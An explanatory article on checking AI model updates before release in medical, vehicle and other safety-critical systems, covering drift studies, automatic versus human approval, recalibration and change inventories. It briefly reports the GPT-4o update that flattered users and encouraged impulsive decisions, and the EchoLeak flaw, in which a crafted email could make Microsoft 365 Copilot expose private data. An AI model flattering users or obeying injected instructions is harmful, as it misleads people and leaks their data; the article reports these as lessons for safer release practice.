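# Automatic and manual updating of AI models in safety-critical systems: what must be verified before an update goes live

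## What a model update is and how it reaches a working system

An AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable settings, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm works through many examples, such as chest X-rays labelled by radiologists, and adjusts the settings until the function's outputs match the labels closely enough. The trained model then turns new inputs into outputs, such as a probability of cancer, the outline of a pedestrian, or a predicted blood glucose level half an hour from now. A model update replaces that function, or changes how a product uses it, after the product has gone into service.

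Developers usually deploy a model as part of a device, vehicle or plant, alongside sensors and ordinary software. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, distinguishes the model from the device. One of its examples is an automated insulin system, in which a model predicts the patient's glucose and a separate function may use the prediction to calculate the dose. Updating that model changes the input to the dosing software, even if the dosing software itself stays the same.

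A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how engineers usually build such systems: they list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, write safety requirements, and test the finished system against them. A trained model fits this process badly because its only specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs. This matters for updates because an engineer can read a changed line of conventional code, but retraining may change millions of parameters at once, and the engineer cannot tell from their values how the model will now behave.

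### Why models change after deployment

The most common reason to update a model is drift, a change over time in the data the model receives or the conditions in which it is used. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways this happens in hospitals. A hospital replaces its records software, and the same facts now arrive in a different format. Wealthier people move into a poor district and bring a different mix of diseases. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and patients who would once have stayed at home come in to ask about it. The model may perform worse after any of these changes, even though the model itself has not changed.

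Other systems need updates because they work in what the National Academies call open worlds, where new things keep turning up. When a new type of vehicle appears on the roads, the makers of a self-driving car have to gather training and test data on it, retrain the perception models, and adjust the path planner so that the car behaves sensibly around it. The Academies treat this cycle of data collection and retraining as a requirement for such systems. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) gives newly discovered vulnerabilities and new regulations as further reasons for updates.

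The proposed replacement for a model (the candidate model) is not necessarily better than the version in use (the current model). More data should help on average, but *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) points out that chance variation in the sample can produce a candidate that performs worse than the current model. Hatherley cites research in which extra training data lowered overall accuracy, or accuracy for the worst-served group, and notes that training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

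### Kinds of update

Retraining fits the model's parameters again on a data set that includes new cases. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specific data set. IMDRF mentions fine-tuning as a way to adapt a general-purpose model whose original data did not represent the patients a device will serve.

Changing a decision threshold does not change the model's parameters. Many models produce a number, which the product turns into a decision by comparing it with a cut-off. IMDRF's example is a thermometer that could report an estimated temperature in degrees or simply "positive" or "negative" for fever. Lowering the cut-off for "positive" from 38.0 to 37.8 °C will make the device detect more real fevers but also flag more healthy people.

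Compression lets a model run on smaller or slower hardware, or produce outputs faster. In one method, distillation, developers train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The small model matches the large one most of the time but not always, so a manufacturer cannot assume that the large model's test results apply to it.

The last kind of update is a supplier's replacement of the whole model. A manufacturer may build its product around another company's general-purpose model. When that company releases a new version, the manufacturer has done no retraining and may know little about what changed. IMDRF lists changes in third-party models among the risks to a device's performance and advises manufacturers to look into a supplier's version history, update frequency, and promised length of support.

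Some updates change the system without changing the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems in which a language model plans and operates software tools, counts as updates any changes to standing instructions, tool descriptions, rules for what the system remembers, and the documents it can look up. Unchanged model weights are therefore poor evidence that the system is unchanged.

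### Automatic, manual and mixed updating

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines automatic and manual updates in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), its guidance on plans that authorise changes to a medical device in advance. An update is automatic when software implements the change, and manual when any step requires "human input, action, review, and/or decision-making". A manufacturer can mix the two, for instance by letting software adjust a threshold within fixed limits while an engineer releases every retrained model. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set such limits explicitly for whatever they automate.

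An update counts as manual if it involves even one human decision, however much of the remaining work software does. The steps that can be automated include collecting data, retraining, testing, approving and installing. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) shows how some of these can be automated without the others. Its system sorts documents, so errors lose money, not lives, but the machinery would look much the same elsewhere. The training collection grows from the documents the system processes, and software can trigger retraining. An update gate, the rule that accepts or rejects a candidate model, then runs two checks. For each class of document that the operator has marked as critical, the candidate's F1 score (a single figure that combines the share of its hits that are correct with the share of true cases it finds) must not fall below the current model's. The candidate must also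 do no worse than the current model on a frozen set of test documents that the system never trains on. Candidates from software-triggered retraining go into a queue marked as pending review.

Updates are manual if a person works through that queue, even though software did the collecting, retraining and testing, and automatic if a rule empties it. A vendor could truthfully describe either arrangement as "automatic retraining", so a buyer has to ask about each step. It is also worth asking what the gate checks, because this one promotes any candidate that trains successfully if the operator has marked no class as critical.

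Automatic installation can also make a manual update look automatic to the people who use the system. Engineers at a manufacturer may study a candidate for weeks and approve it, after which it installs itself overnight on a hospital ward's monitors. The update is manual even though nobody at the hospital, including the nurses who see it arrive, decided on that version, because the manufacturer's engineers did.

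### Where an update goes, and how often

A global update puts the same new model into every device, while a local update differs by site or even by patient. IMDRF divides local changes into customisation, where the installer picks from a range of settings that the manufacturer has already validated, and localisation, where the manufacturer retrains the model on the site's own data. Localisation is much harder to check, since a hundred hospitals may end up with a hundred different models, none of which existed during the original tests.

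Hatherley describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a product at one hospital, then enters matching details for a similar patient into the same product at a second hospital and receives a different diagnosis. Local updates can cause such a disagreement between two hospitals on the same day, while a global update can cause one between last month's diagnosis and this month's.

The other choice is how often to update the model. A locked model keeps its parameters fixed until somebody replaces it, and the FDA describes a device that changes once a year or less as primarily locked. A continuously learning model adjusts its own parameters from the data it receives in use. Hatherley describes a third arrangement between these two, in which the operator monitors performance continuously but updates the model in separate, deliberate steps. Updates can be automatic without continuous learning,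 although the FDA's guidance treats "continuous learning" as another name for automatic implementation. For example, software that installs a newly retrained model every quarter without anyone's approval is updating automatically, but the model is locked between installations.

A model that learns continuously keeps changing after it passes a test, so the version in use is slightly different from the one tested. For such devices, IMDRF therefore wants manufacturers to monitor the learning process as well as the results, and to guard against feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. For example, if a triage model sends too few patients from one group for scans, too few of their diagnoses will be confirmed, and the resulting data may wrongly appear to support the model's decisions.

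*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* treats the timing of updates as a scheduling problem. The goal is to choose update times in advance that get the most value from the deployed models while keeping the expected number of unsafe updates (those that replace a model with a worse one) within a budget. Waiting longer between updates lowers the risk of a bad replacement but leaves an outdated model running. In the paper's analysis, the allowed risk, ε, affects waiting time only through log(1/ε), so cutting the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lengthens the wait by about as much as cutting it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. That is encouraging for anyone who wants strict limits, but the best schedule also depends on how quickly the model improves with new data, which someone has to estimate before the later candidates exist.

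### Characteristics and performance

An update can change a model's characteristics and its performance. Its characteristics include the inputs it accepts, what its outputs mean, how fast it runs and what its makers intend it for. Its performance is how often it is right, and on which cases. Performance needs separate figures for each defined subgroup of cases, such as one patient group or one weather condition, because a better average can hide a decline in one of them.

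Two hypothetical devices in the FDA guidance show that an update can change the inputs a model accepts, or what its output means, without changing its measured performance. The first is software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. After retraining, it has the same false alarm rate and the same sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches), but it can also predict instability before it begins. An alarm that used to mean "this patient is unstable" could now mean "this patient soon will be", and the FDA would want a new application before the manufacturer made that claim. The second device analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its manufacturer extends it to two more smartphones and shows statistically that it performs as well on them as on the original camera.

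### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its intended purpose. For the alarm software, verification would establish that the candidate reaches its stated sensitivity on recorded data, and validation would establish that its alarms help staff on a real ward act in time.

Machine learning engineers often use "validation" for a step within development, when they compare several trained versions and keep the best. The FDA calls that step tuning and does not call it validation. A claim that a company "validated" its model on 10,000 cases could therefore mean either tuning or independent testing. If it means tuning, the cases provide no independent evidence, because they helped to choose the model.

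This difference matters for automatic updating because software can rerun a verification test on stored cases whenever a candidate appears, while validation often involves people using the whole device. IMDRF's concept of clinical evaluation covers the user and the workflow as well as the model. A fast update cycle therefore has to rely on validation done for a previous version, and how far it may do so is disputed. *Provably Safe Model Updates* takes the strict view that a safety-critical update needs complete re-evaluation unless a guarantee was established beforehand. The FDA will consider a plan that repeats only a subset of the original tests if the manufacturer justifies the difference, and it asks whether testing on stored data is enough or whether users need to handle the updated device. Reusing earlier validation is easier to defend when only performance has changed than when the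 meaning of an output has changed, because a change in meaning makes the updated model a different product from the one validated.

### From trigger to use

An update begins with a trigger, which may be a date, a quantity of new data, evidence of drift, a reported fault or a supplier's notice. If the update involves training, the developers gather new cases and set some aside as test data, which they must never use for training. The FDA prefers test data to come from different sites than the training data. The developers then produce the candidate version of the model.

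The candidate is then tested against acceptance criteria, which are pass marks the developers set beforehand. The FDA expects it to be compared with both the last modified version and the original device, so that a series of small changes does not go unnoticed. If the candidate fails and the developers cannot trace the failure to an unrelated cause, they record the failure and do not install the update. If it passes, it is approved either by a person or automatically under a rule.

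Installation usually involves more than the model file. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey covering robots and other machines that act in the physical world, treats the firmware, model and calibration settings as one bundle that engineers validate together and restore together if something goes wrong. It recommends releasing an update first to a small fleet or under restricted conditions, and keeping a tamper-evident record that links each change to the evidence used to authorise it. Users need to be told what has changed, and the labelling has to match the version they now have. The candidate then becomes the current model, and operators' monitoring of it triggers the next update.

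## What automatic and manual updating each gain and risk

With manual updating, the current model stays in use until a person reviews the candidate, so the drift, fault or security hole that prompted the update remains. Automatic updating ends that exposure sooner, but if the candidate is worse than the current model, every connected device may be running it by the next morning. The choice depends on a few quantities, some of which researchers have measured. The best studied is how much a model's performance declines when nobody updates it.

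### How much an ageing model loses

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time, so any change in performance came from the conditions around them.

The study tracked two kinds of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than for one who does not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome happens. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low.

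| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after month 6 | Calibration slope before deployment | Calibration slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened before AUROC did. In the sepsis model's first six months, AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, while the calibration slope dropped to 0.86. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen little wrong, even though the model was by then misstating risks, so a fixed cut-off was triggering alerts for the wrong number of patients.

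Calibration loss was more closely associated with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients, so some of it may call for repairing the data feed rather than a new model. Kopanitsa excluded systems that their operators had retrained, so the study has no comparison group.

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that replayed 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia in the order they happened. Their model predicted how many of each day's patients would need a bed. The hospital admits about 38 children a day. The version they never updated was wrong by 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and by 10.6 in 2024, while a version they retrained every week was wrong by 1.78 in 2024.

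The same simulation gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a slow review would lose. Over the five years, the error was 2.57 beds with weekly retraining, 2.88 with retraining every two months, and 4.08 with yearly retraining. A model replaced every two months is about a month old on average, so a month's delay added about 0.3 beds to the daily error. Retraining takes about five minutes on four high-end processors, so at this hospital nearly all the delay would come from checking the new model.

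The other simulation used data from a hospital that treats both adults and children. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. Without retraining, its average error was 7.42 beds a day; retraining every three or six months reduced this to between 4.02 and 4.48. Without retraining, the model's AUROC was slightly higher over those six years than in training, so AUROC again did not show the decline. Retraining slowed the decline but did not stop it, since bed error rose over the years even in the retrained models.

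A much larger study shows that drift is easy to misread. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) used records from 7.2 million veterans to examine a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The score showed no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. By the end of 2020, the share of flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died within 90 days (the positive predictive value) had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding 18,288 false positives.

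Most of that fall probably did not come from a worse model. The threshold flags the top tenth of veterans by rank, however healthy veterans are as a whole, and the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% to 3.0%. The algorithm caught 48% of cases in both years. At that constant rate, the rarer outcome alone would lower its positive predictive value from about 18% to about 14%. A replacement would have removed few of those false positives unless it ranked patients better. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports a similar pattern in a different measure. Its model's precision-recall score fell from 0.881 to 0.777 as denials became rarer, but its AUROC fell by only 0.035.

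Some models' performance declines little over time. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on each year's patients from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The oldest model had an AUROC of 0.852 and the newest 0.878, while the 2013 model had the highest, at 0.881. AUROC does not measure calibration, which may have worsened, but a hospital with a model like this could take longer to review an update.

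Retraining can help after a sudden change, however. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical models, describes simulations in which retrained sepsis models outperformed static ones after the shifts that COVID-19 caused. But retraining needs reliable labelled outcomes, and even a fully automatic system has to wait for them. In Kopanitsa's study, staff could confirm a sepsis case only after 3 to 14 days, and a diagnosis in the outpatient clinics only after 2 to 8 weeks.

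### A simple model of the trade-off

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) define the cost of a retraining schedule as the cost of the model's mistakes plus the cost of every retraining. They criticise the common practice of retraining whenever software detects drift, because it ignores the cost of retraining and triggers far too many retrainings when that cost is high. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) lists computing, validation, governance and disruption to users as parts of the retraining cost.

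In a safety-critical system, the price of an update also includes the chance that it does harm. A small calculation shows how that chance bears on the choice between releasing a finished candidate at once and holding it for human review. The quantities are:

- q, the chance that a candidate that has passed the automated tests is harmful
- c, the share of those harmful candidates that reviewers catch and stop
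- h, the harm a bad update does per day
- T, the days until somebody notices the harm and ends it
- b, the daily benefit of a good update
- D, the days that review takes

Review avoids an expected harm of c·q·h·T and gives up an expected benefit of (1−q)·b·D. It pays when

c·q·h·T > (1−q)·b·D + the cost of reviewing,

with everything in the same unit, such as missed diagnoses. As an illustration, with invented numbers, take q = 0.05, c = 0.8, h = 10, T = 14, b = 0.2 and D = 30. The left side is 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 × 14 = 5.6. The delayed benefit is 0.95 × 0.2 × 30 = 5.7, so review narrowly fails to pay even before anyone counts the reviewers' salaries. Changing one number at a time gives very different answers.

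| Case | Harm avoided by review | Benefit lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Bad updates do ten times the harm (h = 100) | 56 | 5.7 |
| Harm takes eight weeks to notice (T = 56) | 22.4 | 5.7 |
| Review takes ten days (D = 10) | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Reviewers catch only a fifth of bad updates (c = 0.2) | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| The update fixes something urgent (b = 5) | 5.6 | 142.5 |

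The second and third rows give the reasons for reviewing updates to a cancer detector or a braking system. A bad update to either can do far more harm in a day than a good one does good, and the harm may take weeks to show. A poor ranking of search results in an online shop does little harm, so a month of human review would make no sense there. *A Case-Driven Multi-Agent Framework for E-Commerce Search Relevance* (2026) describes a search model that software retrains and deploys every day, with automatic circuit breakers to stop a bad version.

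Doubling the number of devices doubles both h and b, so fleet size doesn't change how they compare. But the cost of review stays about the same, so a manufacturer with 50,000 devices has less excuse for skipping it than one with 50.

The formula ignores the fact that reviewers sometimes reject good updates, which delays any benefit until the next candidate arrives. Because it uses an expected value, it also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred deaths the same as a one-in-ten chance of one death, which few regulators would accept. Good updates may also do harm at first. Hatherley cites experiments in which people had learned when to trust a model, and an update disrupted that understanding. The joint accuracy of person and model dropped sharply and recovered only as users got to know the new version. The starting values count b from the first day, which makes automatic updating look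 better than it is.

Obtaining the numbers for this calculation is a deeper difficulty. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) acknowledges that such cost models are less useful when the effects of a model's errors are diffuse or contested, because the organisation then cannot estimate their cost. This is true in much of medicine. The calculation can still show which number an argument depends on. For manual updating, that number is usually c, the share of harmful updates that reviewers stop.

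### What human approval adds

An automated test checks only what someone designed it to check, so a person can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, a nurse who tried the FDA's hypothetical alarm software might notice the early alarms that a comparison of sensitivity and false alarms would miss.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI gave the evaluations and the user trial more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update to everyone.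 The problem was clear by the third day after the rollout began, and the company started restoring the old version the next day.

The testers had noticed the fault, but the release went ahead because the people who could stop it trusted the passed tests more. In the formula, c would be zero for that update. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good. The equivalent for a hospital or car maker is to decide in advance what happens when an experienced reviewer objects but cannot point to a failed test.

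### Where human approval fails

The best data on formal approval comes from ordinary software, where companies have run approval boards for decades. In *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Incidents resulted from 1.6% of all changes and from 3.8% of those the firms classed as major, which generally got more scrutiny. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected none all year.

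The boards may still have been useful despite those figures. Major changes are more complicated, and engineers who expect a hard review may withdraw or fix a weak proposal before the board sees it. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year also had fewer incidents. But a board that never rejects a change is hard to count as a safety control, and the FCA suggests that many boards coordinate changes more than they check them.

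DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on software delivery, reports 2019 research that found no evidence that formal approval by people outside the team lowers the share of changes that fail. The research did find support for the idea that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches, which could raise that share. DORA recommends review by a colleague who knows the work, backed by automated tests. This advice needs some care with AI models, because a reviewer who cannot read the change itself depends much more on the test results that somebody has chosen to show.

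A growing volume of updates also weakens human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company where AI tools came to write about 90% of proposed code changes. The number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout, human reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment. The share of changes reviewed by automated tools rose from 19% to 84%.

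The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He et al. caution that reversals miss many defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. They therefore do not conclude that the lost human comments had caught little, or that the automated reviewers replaced them adequately. The reversal count would be an even weaker signal in a system whose failures take weeks to surface.

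Locally retrained models could produce the same backlog in medicine. A manufacturer that retrains a separate model for each of a hundred hospitals every month has 1,200 candidate updates a year to approve. If each takes one working day, the reviews would occupy five or six experts full time. A manufacturer with only one such expert will either build up a queue or approve updates without reviewing them.

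*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, says that human intervention offers little protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. The survey is referring to people who supervise a running machine, but people who approve updates can lack the same things. OpenAI's testers lacked authority, and the reviewers in the study by He and colleagues lacked time. A reviewer who sees only an average score for a new model lacks information.

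None of this research measured c for AI models in safety-critical products. A manufacturer could estimate its own c by adding deliberately damaged candidates to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Without a test like this, there is little evidence for a claim that human approval makes updates safe.

### Urgent security fixes

Slow approval is hardest to defend when the update closes a security hole. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's documents and email. Before Microsoft patched it, an attacker could send a specially written email that might cause the assistant to expose private data without the user clicking on anything. Once attackers know about such a hole, each day of review gives them another day to use it, and b in the formula becomes very large.

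A hasty fix can also do serious damage. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), which describes a product that detects and blocks attacks on language models, points to security vendors whose faulty updates broke their customers' critical systems. The product's developers quickly release signatures, which match known attacks, but hold new machine learning detectors for extra validation because a retrained detector may unexpectedly start blocking legitimate traffic.

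OpenAI did something similar in the flattery case. Late on the Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm, and on the Monday it began the slower work of restoring the old model. A maker of safety-critical equipment could likewise switch off the vulnerable feature, or block inputs that exploit it, while reviewers examine the permanent fix. The stopgap also changes the system and needs at least a quick check, because disabling a feature that clinicians rely on may hurt more patients than the attackers would.

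Emergency changes can be made carefully. In the FCA data, 1.5% of them led to a new incident, slightly below the rate for all changes. That figure probably understates their risk a little, because an emergency change often goes into a system that already has an open incident, and staff may not log a second one. DORA concludes that a company's normal process should be fast enough to use in an emergency. If the emergency route skips the normal tests, staff will have rarely practised it and will be using it under pressure.

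### Mixed designs

Most proposals for safety-critical systems automate part of the process, most commonly by having software do the testing and a person decide on the release. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes pipelines that fetch new data, retrain the model and evaluate the candidate without human help, but require human approval in consequential cases. This shortens D, because the results are ready when the reviewer starts, and it focuses people's attention where h is high. Somebody still has to define "consequential" beforehand, or fewer cases will be treated as consequential whenever the review queue grows.

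Another arrangement lets software install updates within fixed limits. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (2026) tested this approach on recorded data from a system that carries heat by moving fluid. A fast learned model forecasts the system's behaviour ten seconds ahead. When monitoring shows a problem, the software can hold the current model, record an alarm, make a small adjustment or train a new candidate in the background. None of these actions replaces the current model directly. The candidate takes over only if it lowers the average error without worsening the measures of large errors or increasing how often the software has to force a forecast back into its permitted range.

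These gates are stricter than a single accuracy score because they reject a candidate that makes a few terrible forecasts, even if its average is better. They also suit this task unusually well because the true value arrives ten seconds after each forecast, so the software can score a candidate on new data almost at once. For a cancer model, the true outcomes would take weeks or months to arrive.

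Software can also return a system to its old version automatically. In the thermal-hydraulic design, this happens when the model produces outputs that are not finite numbers or when too many forecasts have to be forced back into range. The design also includes a trigger for persistent critical errors, but it was switched off in the reported tests. Automatic return is easier to justify than automatic installation because it restores a model with a record of use, and it can cut T from days to seconds. However, it only responds to faults that the trigger can detect. A check for finite numbers, for example, would not detect that a new model misses 2% more tumours.

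A rollback may also have to restore the data transformations the model depends on, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* points out, because an old model may misread inputs prepared for a new one. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) notes that a web operator can send traffic back to the old version, while a robot's operator must restore the earlier version and then verify again that the robot's rules of operation are in the right state.

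Rolling back to the old version may not be safe. That version still has the drift that prompted the update, and if the update closed a security hole, rolling back reopens it. For security updates, the operator therefore needs a fallback other than the old model, such as running the device with the AI function switched off.

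## Recording everything the update changed

The first check on a candidate model is to list how it differs from the current one. Developers need this list before they measure performance so they can decide which tests to run and whether the old tests still measure the right thing.

Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that every 15 minutes scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Version 1 was a regression with fixed coefficients. Version 2, described in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, is a collection of decision trees that hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 2 did better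 at every site and threshold.

That comparison could not cover one of the differences. On Epic's recommendation, the researchers discarded version 2's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores varied too much. Version 1 had no such restriction, but they left the same patients out of its results for consistency. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases were excluded this way, depending on the health system. Version 2 may well be the better model, but a hospital would have to learn about those patients from a list of the inputs each version needs, because the performance figures leave them out.

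### The inventory

| What to compare | Example of a change that could matter |
|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Cases from a new hospital, or a new definition of the disease |
| Architecture and weights | Decision trees in place of a regression |
| Preprocessing | Software fills in missing values with the average instead of zero |
| Decision thresholds | The alarm sounds at 50 instead of 60 |
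| Accepted inputs | No usable score until a blood count arrives |
| Meaning and calibration of outputs | A score of 40 goes with a 20% risk instead of 30% |
| Speed and memory | An answer takes 80 milliseconds instead of 30 |
| Numerical precision | The device stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 |
| Software dependencies | A new version of the library that runs the model |
| Links to alarms and actuators | The braking controller now acts on the model's distance estimate |

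Someone has to be responsible for the whole list of changes, because different people usually look after different parts of it. Bradley, in *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, notes that laboratories often miss changes to hardware and software libraries because the IT department, not the model's developers, makes them. Standards can also divide the work. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that conventional preprocessing software in a car falls under ISO 26262, the general safety standard for vehicle electronics, even when it feeds a model that falls under the newer ISO/PAS 8800.

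Inputs need particular care because they can change while the model file stays the same. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples in which a new way of measuring an input made a model's predicted risks wrong.

Software can fill in much of the inventory by comparing files, library versions and input formats. It is much worse at detecting a change in what an output means. A manufacturer that wants automatic updates can list in advance which items may change and have the update gate reject any candidate that changes anything else.

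### An old alarm threshold and a new score

A perfectly calibrated risk score matches how often the outcome happens, so P(outcome | score = p) = p. The National Academies want learned components in safety-critical systems to report calibrated uncertainty because other parts of the system act on the reported numbers. An update that changes those numbers can therefore cause harm even if the model is as good as before.

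In an invented example, a ward monitor scores patients from 0 to 100 and sounds an alarm at 60. In one month it scores 10,000 patient-days, 200 of which include an emergency. The candidate model ranks patients in the same order as the current one, but all its scores are 30% lower. With the candidate, the alarm would sound only for patients the current model scores at about 86 or higher, which includes only 90 of the 200 emergencies.

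| | Current model, alarm at 60 | Candidate, alarm at 60 | Candidate, alarm at 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 160 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| False alarms | 490 | 98 | 490 |
| Share of all decisions correct | 94.7% | 97.9% | 94.7% |

The candidate's AUROC is identical because AUROC depends only on the ranking. The share of correct decisions rises because the 392 false alarms avoided outnumber the 70 extra emergencies missed. An update gate that checked both figures would install this candidate. Moving the threshold to 42, which is 70% of 60, restores the old behaviour exactly.

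The lower scores could come from a real improvement. The ageing sepsis model in Kopanitsa's study overstated high risks, so a better calibrated replacement would give the same patients lower scores. A threshold staff chose for the exaggerated scores would then be too high.

Epic's thresholds show the same problem in a real product. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* gives 6 as the company's recommended alarm threshold for version 1. The suggested starting point for version 2 is 25, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). An alarm at 25 would have flagged about 14% of the 31,951 hospital stays in that study. The score reached 13 in at least a quarter of stays, so a hospital that had kept the old threshold of 6 would have flagged at least a quarter of them. The right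 threshold for version 2 also varies between hospitals. After local training, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues, although differences between the systems' patients probably explain some of that range.

Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the meaning of the score fixed. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method for security software, which developers retrain constantly. After each retraining, they run the new model on a large sample of harmless cases and use the results to convert its raw scores to published ones. They set the conversion so that 1 in 1,000 harmless cases always score 0.5 or higher, which lets customers leave their alarms at 0.5. In a test on card fraud, for target false alarm rates down to 1 in 1,000,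 the rates on new data differed from their targets by no more than 2.3% of the target.

The number of harmless cases needed is roughly n = 4/(r²p), where p is the target false alarm rate and r is the acceptable relative error. A target rate of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 25% requires about 64,000 cases. The ward monitor's 5% rate would require about 1,280 for the same relative error. The method does not control the share of emergencies the model catches, which Berlin leaves to a separate comparison.

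Sometimes recalibration is the only update a model needs. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that shifting all the predicted risks together was more reliable than refitting the model when the score was wrong by a similar amount for everyone and recent outcomes were scarce. Shifting the risks also moves patients across any fixed alarm threshold, so it belongs in the inventory of changes.

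### Tracing each change to hazards and tests

Impact analysis works out what each change could affect. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, requires it whenever a modification touches an earlier stage of development. As *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) explains, engineers must determine which software modules the change affects and which safety work they have to repeat. For a model update, the steps are roughly these:

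1. Write down the reason for each difference in the inventory.
2. Find the safety requirements that depend on the changed item, and the hazards those requirements control.
3. Find the tests that support each requirement, and decide whether their results still hold.
4. Repeat the tests whose results no longer hold, and add tests for any new hazard.

In the ward monitor example, the update changed the scale of the score. This affects the requirement that the alarm catch, say, 75% of emergencies, which controls the hazard of staff overlooking a deteriorating patient. The alarm caught 80% in the earlier test, but that test used the old scale. Engineers therefore repeat the test with the candidate model connected to the real alarm, find that it catches 45%, and reject the update.

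An unexplained difference stops the update at the first step. Suppose the developers meant only to add new cases, but the candidate also expects images of a different size. They may have used the wrong preprocessing code or picked up the wrong file, or somebody may have tampered with the candidate. Until they know the cause, they cannot tell which hazards to consider, even if the test results are good.

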